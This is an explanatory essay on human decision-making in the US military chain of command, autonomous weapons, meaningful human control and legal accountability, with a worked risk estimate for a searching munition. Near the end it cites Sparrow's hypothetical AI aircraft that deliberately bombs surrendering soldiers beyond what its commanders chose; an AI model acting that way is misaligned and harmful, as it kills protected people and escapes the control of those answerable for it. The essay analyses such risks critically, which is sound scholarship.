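# Human Decisions in the Military Chain of Command and the Limits of Automating It

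## The military chain of command and the places where a machine can enter it

A chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass from the head of a country's armed forces down to the person or unit that carries them out. In the United States, the president is at the top, as commander in chief. Most public debate about machines in war concerns the other end of the chain, where autonomous weapons operate. Once someone activates these weapons, they select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have held expert meetings on them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. But many human decisions come before such a weapon strikes, including the decisions to fight, to put targets on a list, and to send the weapon. A machine could in principle make any of these decisions, and the reasons for and against letting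 it do so differ for each.

### From the president to the operator

Congress set the top of the American chain of command by statute. Under section 162 of *Title 10*, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, the chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense (who has also used the title "secretary of war" since September 2025), and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command, "unless otherwise directed by the President". A combatant command is a headquarters with a broad, continuing mission and forces from more than one service, such as U.S. Central Command, whose area includes much of the Middle East. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control and command of the military, the military departments organise, train and equip forces, then provide them to the combatant commands, which run the operations.

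The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may give advice and pass on orders but has no command authority and is outside this chain, though outsiders might take the chairman for the head of the armed forces. Congress settled the present arrangement in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, after Operation Eagle Claw in Iran in 1980 and the deployment of Marines to Beirut in 1983 had gone badly. Some observers blamed confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. The modern chain is partly meant to ensure that everyone in it knows whose orders to follow.

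The statute names no links in the chain below the combatant commander. Section 164 of the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces leaves it to that commander to set the chain below and to assign functions to subordinate commanders, who answer to him or her. In Central Command, an order to the fleet might go to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, then to a group of ships, then to one ship's captain, and finally to an operator, the person at the console who runs the weapon.

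Official wording treats command as something that a person holds. Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quote the Department of Defense's 2020 dictionary, which defines command and control as the authority and direction that "a properly designated commander" exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. The definition does not include the word "human", probably because the drafters saw no need for it. Congress was more specific about combatant commanders, requiring the president to choose an officer who has the required joint training and has served a full tour in a joint post as a general or admiral. The president can waive those qualifications, but only for "an officer", so software could not hold the post unless Congress changed the statute. The same would apply to the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command that a Senate committee's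 defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would create, at least if it became a combatant command like the others. An officer would have to command it even if its forces were machines.

### In, on and out of the loop

The American definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive better known by its number, 3000.09. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. To engage a target is to attack it, and an engagement is one attack on one target, from detection to strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons points out that the test is mainly what the human operator does. The sophistication of the software does not affect whether a weapon meets the definition.

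Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has chosen the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. Choosing a model of tank is not enough. A missile that an operator fires at the tank column on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if the two carry the same explosive and hit the same vehicle.

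People in the field more often describe these differences by where the human is relative to a "loop", the cycle of selecting and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active.

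*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report to the Dutch government by the Advisory Council on International Affairs and an advisory body on international law, gives examples of these positions. It classes the Tomahawk cruise missile as having a human in the loop, since a person picks its target and can change it in flight. Goalkeeper, a defensive system on frigates that destroys incoming missiles, and the Patriot air defence system have a human on the loop. The Israeli Harpy, an unmanned aircraft, has a human out of the loop. It flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks enemy radars that match its programmed criteria, so its operators know what kind of target it will hit but not which one.

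A human on the loop may not be able to intervene in time. Goalkeeper has so little time to deal with a missile that, as the councils admit, its controllers may be unable to stop it before it fires at the wrong target. They could shut the system down afterwards, but they would effectively have been out of the loop for that first shot.

The councils and the Department of Defense also disagree about which of these weapons to call autonomous. The Dutch definition covers only weapons whose attacks no human can stop after launch. The American definition also covers supervised weapons, such as the Goalkeeper. There is no agreed international definition, and the list of autonomous weapons already in service is short under the Dutch definition and much longer under the American one.

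The more useful Dutch contribution, at least for questions about command, was to point out that people use "loop" for two different things. The narrow loop consists of the steps of selecting and attacking one specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process around those steps, including setting objectives, choosing weapons, weighing the consequences for civilians and deciding to deploy. NATO runs this process in six steps:

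1. set the end state and the commander's objectives;
2. develop and rank the targets;
3. analyse which capabilities would suit them;
4. take the commander's decision and assign forces;
5. plan and carry out the mission;
6. assess the result.

The narrow loop is part of step five. A Harpy removes people only from that loop, and they still do everything else. The councils could therefore argue that the weapon makes no decisions and only performs actions under human rules in response to signals from its sensors.

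That seems right about the Harpy, but it gets less convincing as the instructions get looser. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) show why with a series of cases in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision that people made before it left the ship. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship works from a less precise description. An unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any contact that it classifies as a threat has a good deal to interpret. The paper concludes that no clear boundary separates carrying out a decision from making one, and that experts have to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders. The difficulty grows higher up the chain because orders are vaguer there. An order to "attack radars of this type inside this box" leaves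 little open, while an order to "keep the strait safe for shipping" leaves nearly all of a planning staff's work still to be done.

The councils borrowed the phrase "beyond the wider loop" to describe where humans would be if they no longer took any part in the targeting process.

### Three levels of decision and one imagined operation

Armed forces sort their decisions into levels. Tactical decisions are about how to fight an engagement or battle. Operational decisions are about how to arrange engagements and target lists into a campaign. Strategic decisions are about whether to fight, for what ends, and when to escalate or stop.

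Van Diggelen and colleagues use a finer division, into 24 stages, to show that a military operation has no single decision-maker. They took it from *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a chart from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The chart is drawn as an iceberg with the strike at its tip, because outsiders see only the last stages. The Spanish edition, *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), has two political stages, four strategic, seven operational, five of tactical planning and six of tactical execution. Eighteen of the 24 therefore come before any person or machine starts searching for the target. This count is only a rough guide, because the chart is a simplification and covers only targeting operations. It leaves out direct contact between enemy forces and self-defence,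 where there may be hardly any stages before force is used.

The table below shows the levels in an imagined operation. A hostile state is firing missiles from trucks on its coast at merchant ships in a strait, and the United States decides to stop it. The first two rows together cover the political and strategic stages of the UNIDIR chart. The times are rough guesses for this one case.

| Level | Who decides | What they decide | Time available | What a machine does there today |
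|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: going to war | The president | Whether to use force, to what end, when to stop | Days or weeks, far less after a surprise attack | Offers recommendations and predictions of the enemy's moves |
| Strategic: setting limits | The secretary of defense and the combatant commander, under the president | Military objectives, rules of engagement, permitted kinds of target | Days | The same |
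| Operational | The combatant commander and subordinate commanders, with their staffs | Which launchers, depots and radars go on the list, in what order, and which weapons suit them | Hours to days | Supports the staff in the targeting process |
| Tactical: planning | A commander at sea | Whether to send armed drones over a stretch of coast, for how long, against what type of truck | Hours, or minutes if a launcher turns up unexpectedly | Supports mission planning |
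| Tactical: execution | The operator, unless the weapon is already acting alone | Whether this truck is a launcher, and whether to strike it | Seconds to minutes | Searches and tracks; some weapons also strike without approval |

The evidence for the last column is uneven. For strikes, Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine's army uses loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack), which apply force without human approval in the final stage. Wartime reports are uncertain, but these concern weapons in use. In the middle rows, the machines are mostly decision-support systems, software that analyses information and suggests a course of action. A 2025 policy note from the Dutch research centre HCSS describes their use across different stages of the joint targeting cycle, the procedure by which staffs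 choose and assess targets. At the top, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists recommendations on military strategy, and attempts to predict or pre-empt an adversary's actions, among the things such systems can produce, but that does not show how often a president or a minister has relied on them.

Decisions near the top of the table also limit the ones below, sometimes long after they are made. Rules of engagement, for example, set when and how forces may use force, and they may be stricter than the law but never more permissive. Another example is the non-combatant casualty threshold, the number of civilian casualties above which a commander must ask a higher level for permission. If a launcher parks beside a fish market, the threshold determines whether the commander at sea may approve the strike or must ask a higher level. UNIDIR warns against confusing this number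 with the legal test of proportionality, since it only determines who must approve. A computer can easily compare a casualty estimate with the threshold, but a person still has to choose the threshold, which the sensor data doesn't supply.

Two bodies of international law apply to decisions in the chain of command. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties may use force once fighting has begun. It obliges them to attack only where military necessity requires it, to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. The law on resort to force governs when a state may use force against another state. The United Nations Charter generally prohibits such force, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. In the imagined operation, the president's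 decision to strike must satisfy the law on resort to force, while the operator's attack on the truck must satisfy the law of armed conflict. Decisions at the strategic level, which sets objectives and rules of engagement, must satisfy both.

### Three different questions about automation

Arguments about "automating war" run together at least three questions, and an answer to one of them may be no help with the others.

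A weapon can act alone, within limits, once someone has sent it, as the Harpy did before 2015. People still disagree about where and against what such a weapon should be used, and how much the person who decides to deploy it needs to know about it. American policy does not prohibit these weapons, but it calls for human judgment about how, when, where and why to use them. This requirement applies to the wider loop.

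If machines filled every rank below a human commander in chief, the president in the imagined operation would still decide to protect the strait and could still call the operation off. Software would set the objectives, draw up the target list, choose the weapons, send the drones and strike the trucks. The president would be the only person left in the wider loop, at the point furthest from the strikes. A drone that recognises launchers reliably would be poor evidence that this could work, because recognising a launcher has little in common with deciding which of two hundred targets matters most to a campaign, or how many civilian casualties should require referring a decision to a higher level. The statute that reserves combatant commands for officers would also be an obstacle, although Congress could amend it.

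If a machine replaced the commander in chief, no human would have decided to send anything, and the people of the country would be completely outside the wider loop. In the United States, this would take more than a change in military policy, because the Constitution gives the office to the president. The machine would also have to choose the goals, within whatever limits Congress and the law impose, whereas every rank below the president is given goals and has to find ways to achieve them. Someone who calls automated war impossible may be thinking of a machine in the president's role, and someone who replies that it has already started may be thinking of the Harpy, in which case their claims don't conflict.

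## How the human decision moves from firing to deployment

A soldier with a rifle decides to use force at the moment of firing, with the target in view. People who launch a Harpy can neither pick the individual radar it attacks nor stop the attack, so their last chance to decide is before launch. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Dutch advisory body on international law therefore concluded that the decisive choice about using force moves to an earlier point, when a commander sends the weapon and someone activates it. This deployment decision is the human choice to send or activate an autonomous weapon in a given place, for a given time, against a given type of target.

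The councils included this decision in their 2015 definition, under which the weapon acts on criteria people have set beforehand, "following a human decision to deploy the weapon". A machine that chose its own missions would fall outside the definition. The councils called this a "fully autonomous weapon" and considered it a much more distant prospect.

Older weapons had already moved the decision by smaller amounts. In the Second World War, Germany used a torpedo that ran for 400 metres, then switched on its microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College Press, describes a Cold War mine that moved the decision much further. The Mark 60 CAPTOR lay on the seabed, listened for submarines while ignoring surface ships, and launched a torpedo when it detected one. People chose where to lay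 it and what it would respond to, but not which submarine it would attack or when.

### What people settle before the launch

NATO's six targeting steps show how much people can decide before they launch such a weapon. In the imagined strait operation, the commander might want to use a weapon like the Harpy against the radars that help the launchers find ships.

In step one, the commander's objective is to stop the attacks on shipping. The objective must be lawful and within any United Nations mandate. The rules of engagement might also forbid attacks more than 30 kilometres inland, and that limit later becomes one edge of the weapon's search area.

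In step two, the staff develops and ranks the targets. For an ordinary air strike, it would identify particular radars and check that each one contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. With a Harpy, the staff has to make this judgment about a type, such as every radar that emits a certain signal. If a civilian port uses the same model to manage its traffic, the type is too broad. The staff also draws up a no-strike list of hospitals, embassies and cultural sites. Because the weapon responds to signals rather than places, if the enemy parks a radar beside a listed hospital, the list protects the hospital only if the planners have kept it outside the search area.

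Step three matches weapons to targets. A searching weapon is best suited to mobile radars, because nobody can give their coordinates in advance. In step four, the commander decides and assigns forces, relying on detailed estimates of likely civilian harm. Planners can study the buildings around a single known radar, but for a search they need an estimate that holds for every place in the area where a matching radar might be.

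Step five produces the mission plan, which sets the boundaries of the search, its duration, the launch time and the precautions for civilians. By the time someone activates the weapon, people have decided the type of target, the area, the period and the rules, but not which object the weapon will attack, or exactly where and when within those limits.

Step six is assessing the result, which is difficult. Deveraux points out that weapons operating far beyond the range at which people can track them may strike without anyone knowing. He proposes later surveillance to confirm the strikes and a digital system to account for every weapon a unit has activated. Without something like this, the commander would make the next deployment decision knowing little about the results of the last one. In practice, staffs go back and forth between the steps, and the councils call their own table of the steps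 a simplification.

### Estimating the risk of a search

The councils say nobody can justify deploying an autonomous weapon without first quantifying its effect on civilians. They don't show how to quantify this effect, but the basic calculation is short. The numbers that follow are invented.

A commander wants to send a weapon with several munitions to search the coast for missile trucks. It scans a strip 2 km wide at 100 km/h for one hour, so it covers 2 × 100 × 1 = 200 square kilometres. On average, each square kilometre contains 0.5 civilian look-alikes, such as lorries with roughly the shape and heat of a launcher. The weapon has a 1% chance of attacking each look-alike that it scans. The expected number of wrong attacks is the product of the three figures:

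200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1

When the average is one wrong attack, there may be none, or three. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each number of rare, independent events from their average. For an average of 1, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. If the commander cuts the search to six minutes, the weapon covers 20 square kilometres, the expected number of wrong attacks falls to 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls to 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 10%.

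The weapon's software makes the same number of mistakes per lorry in both cases. The commander has reduced the risk only by reducing the area the weapon searches. The weapon will therefore also find about a tenth as many launchers, if they are spread evenly along the coast.

The calculation assumes that the weapon never scans the same lorry twice, that the look-alikes are scattered at random, that their number stays the same during the flight, and that the weapon does not run out of munitions. It counts wrong attacks, not deaths, so an attack on a lorry with one person in it counts the same as an attack on a school bus with forty.

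The most doubtful assumption is that the mistakes are independent. Suppose that all the look-alikes are the same model of delivery lorry, and that the 1% is the chance that the software mistakes every one of them for a launcher on a given flight. The average for unlimited munitions is still one wrong attack per flight. But 99 flights in 100 would have no wrong attacks, and on the other one the weapon would attack lorry after lorry until it ran out of munitions. A commander who knows only the average cannot distinguish this weapon from one that makes scattered errors.

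To make the estimate, the commander needs to know how many look-alikes are on this coast at this time of day. That requires recent surveillance, because a market or a harvest could double the number. The 1% error rate has to come from tests against vehicles like the ones there. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, testers would need about 300 look-alikes in a row without a wrong attack. If the true rate is 3%, the one-hour search would produce three wrong attacks on average, with a 95% chance of at least one.

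The councils describe much the same requirement in words. The commander should know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors, whether the target description in its software could also match false targets, and in which conditions its behaviour becomes uncertain. They add that the commander should show more restraint because of the long gap between activation and attack, and cannot later cite that gap to claim that the result was unforeseeable. The commander may be criminally liable for a reckless deployment.

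The American military has faced this problem with a real weapon. Deveraux describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small powered weapon that the Air Force wanted to use to search a broad area and attack mobile ground targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the mission time increased, both of which the commander in the example can reduce.

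During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, the Army fired artillery shells that released submunitions to search for vehicles on their own. Each submunition scanned a circle only about 150 metres across, or 0.018 square kilometres. With the invented figures above, each scan would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of leading to a wrong attack. The comparison is rough because real look-alikes aren't spread evenly over the ground. Still, the difference in area may explain much of why commanders accepted this weapon and the Pentagon's leaders rejected the other.

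Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, identified similar factors. As the councils summarise its view, the risk to civilians rises when a weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, uses a broader description of its target, or works where more people and objects match that description. Time and area determine the 200 square kilometres, and the 0.5 is the number of matching objects. A broader description would raise either the number of look-alikes or the 1%, or both.

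### Control of the process or of each attack

Most people in the debate over these weapons accept that the decision to deploy one matters, but they disagree about whether it is enough for meaningful human control. That standard has no agreed definition, but the idea is that people must have enough information, time and influence over a weapon's use for their control to be real.

Deveraux thinks a good deployment decision is enough. In his view, the usual talk of people in, on or out of the loop focuses too much on the last moments of a strike. People design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so "a human is always in the loop". He wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop to cover all of this. Under that definition, no weapon could be outside human control.

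If design decisions count as keeping a human in the loop, then people also control a landmine that kills a farmer twenty years after a war. Every weapon would meet that definition, so meeting it would be little evidence that a particular deployment was a good one.

Deveraux's more useful contribution is a set of conditions for deployment under four headings: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. For certification, he proposes a special qualification for those who plan with and operate autonomous weapons. Training would include coursework and simulated missions, and one organisation would run it. On authority, he would let a division or a joint task force release the most controversial weapons, those that work deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release others. He warns against reserving the decision for the secretary of war or the combatant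 commanders, because that would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that nobody could use when needed.

The restrictions would come mainly from a planning checklist. The staff would have to write down flight paths, the area where the weapon may attack and how long it may operate without human contact. The staff would also narrow the list of permitted targets for each phase of the operation and give the tactical reason for using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications or a lack of air support. For accountability, Deveraux wants investigations after unintended attacks and perhaps a database of mishaps, similar to the military's system for aviation safety.

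Deveraux argues that when a trained and certified staff plans a lawful attack in this way, it exercises the human judgment that American policy requires. But a staff could complete his checklist for either the one-hour search or the six-minute search. It would have to record the duration, and somebody would still have to decide whether a 63% chance of a wrong attack is too high. His framework lists what commanders should consider but deliberately leaves most such limits to them, because he thinks sweeping bans would make the weapons less useful.

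The councils also look for control in the whole process, but they set more conditions for it. People must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. They need enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to comply with the law, and the weapon needs realistic testing and properly trained operators. In their view, an operator who approves every attack by pressing a button when it lights up, and knows nothing else, has no meaningful control.

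Article 36 wants human control over individual attacks. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, says more specifically that the commander should have full awareness of the target area, be able to respond to changes since the planning, and be able to call off the attack quickly. The councils reply that people have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and that the ability to abort an attack in flight is recent.

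The reply is a good answer to the demand for full awareness, which most artillery would fail to meet. It is a weaker defence of the Harpy, because the crew gives up both the ability to recall the weapon and the choice of its particular target. A catapult crew could not call back the stone, but they had chosen the wall it would hit.

A 2018 American working paper, which Deveraux cites, makes a better comparison. Using an autonomous weapon that can attack only inside an enemy headquarters complex is much like shelling the complex, since the whole area is a lawful target. That seems right, but the comparison is hard to extend to 200 square kilometres of coast with a few launchers. As the councils themselves explain, the law forbids treating an area as a single military target when it contains only a few scattered targets among a concentration of civilians.

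### The objections in the Dutch parliament

The Dutch cabinet accepted the councils' approach in March 2016, and members of the lower house then questioned it in writing. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) contains their questions and the ministers' answers. Labour members asked whether the idea of a wider loop had created an extra category that made the definition too generous. They also asked what the control was meant to apply to, since "autonomous" might simply mean "without meaningful human control". The green party GroenLinks said the government should insist on a person who is at least on the loop, and called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

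The ministers answered that a weapon could in principle select and attack targets autonomously if humans had enough control before and after, and if its use was lawful. Members of the liberal party D66 pointed out that planners may use wrong or incomplete intelligence, and asked whether people must still be able to intervene once the weapon is on its way. The ministers said no, because their definition assumed that nobody could intervene at that point.

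The ministers also answered a question from GroenLinks about whether a weapon might make several attacks without meaningful human control, or even fight a whole war on preset instructions with an evaluation afterwards. According to the Tweede Kamer record, they could not imagine either and said there must be meaningful human control at every attack. Article 36 takes a similar position, so the disagreement is partly about whether one decision, taken before launch, can count as control over several attacks that follow.

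It also matters what counts as one attack. In explaining the proportionality test, the councils treat a series of directly related attacks as a single attack. On that reading, a commander who sends the weapon along the coast to hit ten launchers may have made one decision about one attack. If each launcher counts separately, the commander has left ten attacks to the weapon without seeing the surroundings of any of them. Counting them separately seems better suited to protecting civilians in this case, because the launchers may be fifty kilometres apart, and the commander cannot judge the risk to a village at one end of the strip from what they know about a field at the other.

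At the time, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said, in a statement the ministers quoted, that it was unclear whether control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control while the weapon was selecting and attacking targets. By 2021, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), the ICRC was arguing that people must be able to supervise autonomous weapons effectively, intervene in time and deactivate them. Even a careful deployment decision would not meet that standard on its own.

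### Whether a decision made in advance can survive a change

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defends deciding in advance by comparing it to an advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient writes down which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems. Before an operation, the people with authority would work out with experts what the system may do in future situations and record it in an explicit agreement that investigators could examine if something went wrong.

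Some machines act at speeds that don't suit human attention. A defence against a cyberattack may be over before anyone has understood it. An underwater vehicle on surveillance may do nothing of interest for so long that its operator stops paying attention, and a swarm has too many members to follow at once. Devitt proposes that commanders practise with simulations that slow the fast systems down and speed the slow ones up, so that they can work through the decisions at human speed. They would do the careful reasoning before combat, because it cannot keep up with such systems once combat begins. Devitt offers only a method, without specific legal requirements or operational limits, and leaves open whether the systems will behave predictably enough.

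The comparison with medicine has two weaknesses. A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that the situation is not the one the patient had in mind, but no one is in a position to do this when a weapon operates with a human out of the loop.

Changed circumstances were also a main worry of the Dutch critics. Socialist members asked about a weapon that stays in the air for a long time while the situation below changes. D66 passed on a criticism from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, that preset criteria can quickly go out of date in a fast-moving war. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the ministers replied that commanders do not deploy a weapon they judge unsuitable, for instance because relevant circumstances may change. The ministers declined to draw an exact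 line, since every situation is different.

Taken strictly, this reply would prevent the launch of most searching weapons, because something relevant may change within almost any hour on an inhabited coast in wartime. The ministers partly accepted this and said that, with 2016 technology, very few situations would allow lawful use.

An estimate of risk can quickly go out of date. In the invented search, suppose that a town starts to evacuate half an hour into the flight, and the density of look-alikes in the remaining 100 square kilometres rises from 0.5 to 4 per square kilometre. The expected number of wrong attacks in the second half of the flight then rises from 0.5 to 4. If the munitions last, the expected number for the whole flight is 4.5. The chance of at least one wrong attack is about 99%, compared with the 63% the commander approved, even though the weapon and its instructions haven't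 changed.

A directive could deal with some changes by including conditions that the weapon's sensors can check. In Deveraux's example of a mission against supply convoys, drones might attack only if they see at least three vehicles together or a bulk fuel carrier. This would spare a farmer driving alone, but during an evacuation it would allow an attack on a line of buses carrying the civilians it was meant to protect. The planners could add a rule about buses if they thought of it, but the drone's sensors could not detect that the two governments had agreed to a ceasefire ten minutes earlier.

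For this reason, advance directives look most convincing for fast defensive systems. Goalkeeper acts within seconds, against missiles that resemble little else, so a decision about one of them has little time to become outdated. Advance directives look least convincing for weapons that search slowly over inhabited land, although Devitt offers the same remedy for both slow and fast systems.

A time limit helps even against unforeseen changes, because the directive expires whether or not the weapon has detected anything. Ten six-minute flights would cover the same 200 square kilometres as one hour-long flight, and if nothing changed, the total chance of a wrong attack would still be about 63%. But the commander would have nine opportunities to look at the results, hear about the evacuation and stop. Each flight would need its own deployment decision, which partly meets what Article 36 asks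 for without requiring a person to approve every strike.

Radio contact could achieve the same without a landing. In one of Deveraux's scenarios, drones circle over a piece of ground as an "aerial minefield", which the commander can switch off to let neutral traffic through. If communications fail, however, the drones would carry on alone within their limits. They would then be acting on the commander's earlier decision when nobody could correct it. A rule that stopped the drones whenever they lost contact would avoid this but make them far less useful deep in enemy territory, where jamming is likely and where Deveraux sees some of the best reasons for using them.

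## Why the law requires a person who decides

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people and states, which is the main legal reason for having a person who decides somewhere in the chain of command. If a drone attacks a line of buses because the buses match its instructions, no court can try the drone. Investigators would examine what the commander and the staff knew before the launch and what they did about it. Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that with certain machines, investigators would find nobody to blame.

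### The duties of those who plan an attack

The fullest list of these duties is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the protections of the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching any attack they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. In the strait operation, that phrase would cover the staff officers who draw up the target list, the commander who sends a searching weapon along the coast and the operator who picks out a truck.

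The wording alone doesn't prove that a machine can't decide, because only people planned attacks in 1977 and the drafters had little reason to think about software. The ICRC makes a better argument in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It argues that the rules on attack call for judgements that depend on the situation, and that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must make those judgements themselves, without delegating them to a machine, and remain accountable for them.

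Distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military targets, shows what kind of judgement the ICRC means. Missiles, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, and the ICRC says that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects like these, mostly where there are no civilians. Other objects become military objectives only through their use. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but if it is back on its normal route by the afternoon, it is protected again, even though its shape, heat and speed are the same. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders also gains protection, sometimes within seconds. Better sensors might detect some of these changes, so this argument depends partly on the limits of current machines.

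Better sensors help less with proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose a launcher is parked beside a fish market. Destroying it an hour before a convoy enters the strait might save several ships, while destroying it after it has fired its last missile would achieve much less. Software could estimate the deaths in the market and perhaps the chance that the launcher will fire. But the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive for each ship saved, so somebody has to make that judgment and defend it.

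The duty of precaution requires attackers to compare their options. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, explains that if several weapons or tactics would achieve the same advantage, the commander must choose the one with the least risk to civilians. Miller imagines an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks. A commander might send it along roads far from any town and keep the attack helicopters for the towns, where pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians. If tests showed that the weapon mistook civilian vehicles for tanks much less often than people do, using it might help fulfil the duty of precaution. The law could therefore favour a machine for the narrow loop, but a person would still have to compare the options.

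It is less clear how certain that person must be. The ICRC says that users of an autonomous weapon must ensure in advance that every possible strike will comply with the law, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for changes they could reasonably foresee. Taken literally, this would rule out the hypothetical one-hour coastal search, in which the commander expects one wrong attack on average. Miller sets a less strict standard, under which errors limit where a commander can lawfully use the weapon, and the commander must add controls until the risk to civilians is no longer excessive.

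Miller's reading is closer to the text of Article 57, which requires what is feasible rather than certainty. But what is feasible depends partly on the choice of weapon. A pilot can take a second look at a lorry before firing. If a commander instead sends a weapon that gives nobody that chance, it would be odd for this choice to reduce the duty to verify. The ICRC's strict standard makes more sense as a response to this problem, even if no commander could meet it perfectly.

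The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it. It accepts many of the same duties, either as customary law or because they match long-standing American practice. Miller cites the Department of Defense's law of war manual to show that American commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions and refrain from disproportionate attacks. A separate directive requires them to investigate credible reports of violations.

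But American officials have objected to the phrase "meaningful human control". Their delegation in Geneva called it ambiguous and said the real issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The United States and supporters of the phrase therefore disagree mainly about how much control those duties require. None of them expressly requires a person to approve each strike.

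### Individual crimes, command responsibility and the state

The simplest form of responsibility is direct liability, in which a person answers for their own crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. In general, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have read to mean virtual certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard, recklessness, for attacks on civilians. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, but it can prosecute its own forces for violations of the law of war.

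Command responsibility is a commander's criminal liability for crimes by subordinates. A subordinate must first have committed a crime, and the prosecution must then prove three further elements:

1. **A superior relationship with effective control.** The accused must have had the real ability to prevent or punish the crime. A formal title is not enough if the accused had no power over the people involved.
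2. **Knowledge.** The commander must have known about the crimes, or must be someone who should have known. Miller adds that commanders have to seek out information that is reasonably available to them, so they cannot shelter behind assurances that they had reason to doubt.
3. **Failure to prevent or punish.** The commander must have failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within their power, which can include reporting the crime to the authorities.

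The doctrine of command responsibility applies at every level of command, up to the commander in chief, and to civilian leaders of the military. Under the Rome Statute, though, prosecutors must prove more about what a civilian superior knew. They must show that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon even before a court considers the three elements. A weapon cannot commit a crime, because it cannot have the guilty mind that crimes require, and it is equipment rather than a subordinate. The doctrine could apply to an admiral who let a ship's captain send weapons recklessly into a crowded port, if the captain's decision was itself a crime. It fits the captain less well, because no human subordinate of the captain committed a crime. The captain would have to be directly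 liable, which usually requires proof of intent or knowledge. Courts would have to stretch the doctrine to hold a commander liable for a weapon's actions in the same way as for a soldier's, though Miller sometimes writes as if it already allowed this.

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. Sending a weapon is such an act, so a government could not escape responsibility by arguing that software chose the target. But state responsibility punishes no one, and a family whose lorry was hit may have no court in which to claim. State responsibility also normally requires a violation, so if a commander takes every feasible precaution and the weapon still destroys the lorry, the state may owe nothing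 under this law.

To address this problem, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in a 2016 article, *War Torts*, that states should be liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a war crime. This would help victims without convicting a commander for something he or she could not have foreseen.

### The argument that responsibility disappears

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the buyers about its limits, and they could not predict what a machine that learns from experience would do. The commanding officer sent the machine but did not decide what it attacked, and Sparrow argued that the more autonomous the machine is, the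 less fair it is to blame the officer. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. He compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are not mature enough to bear full responsibility.

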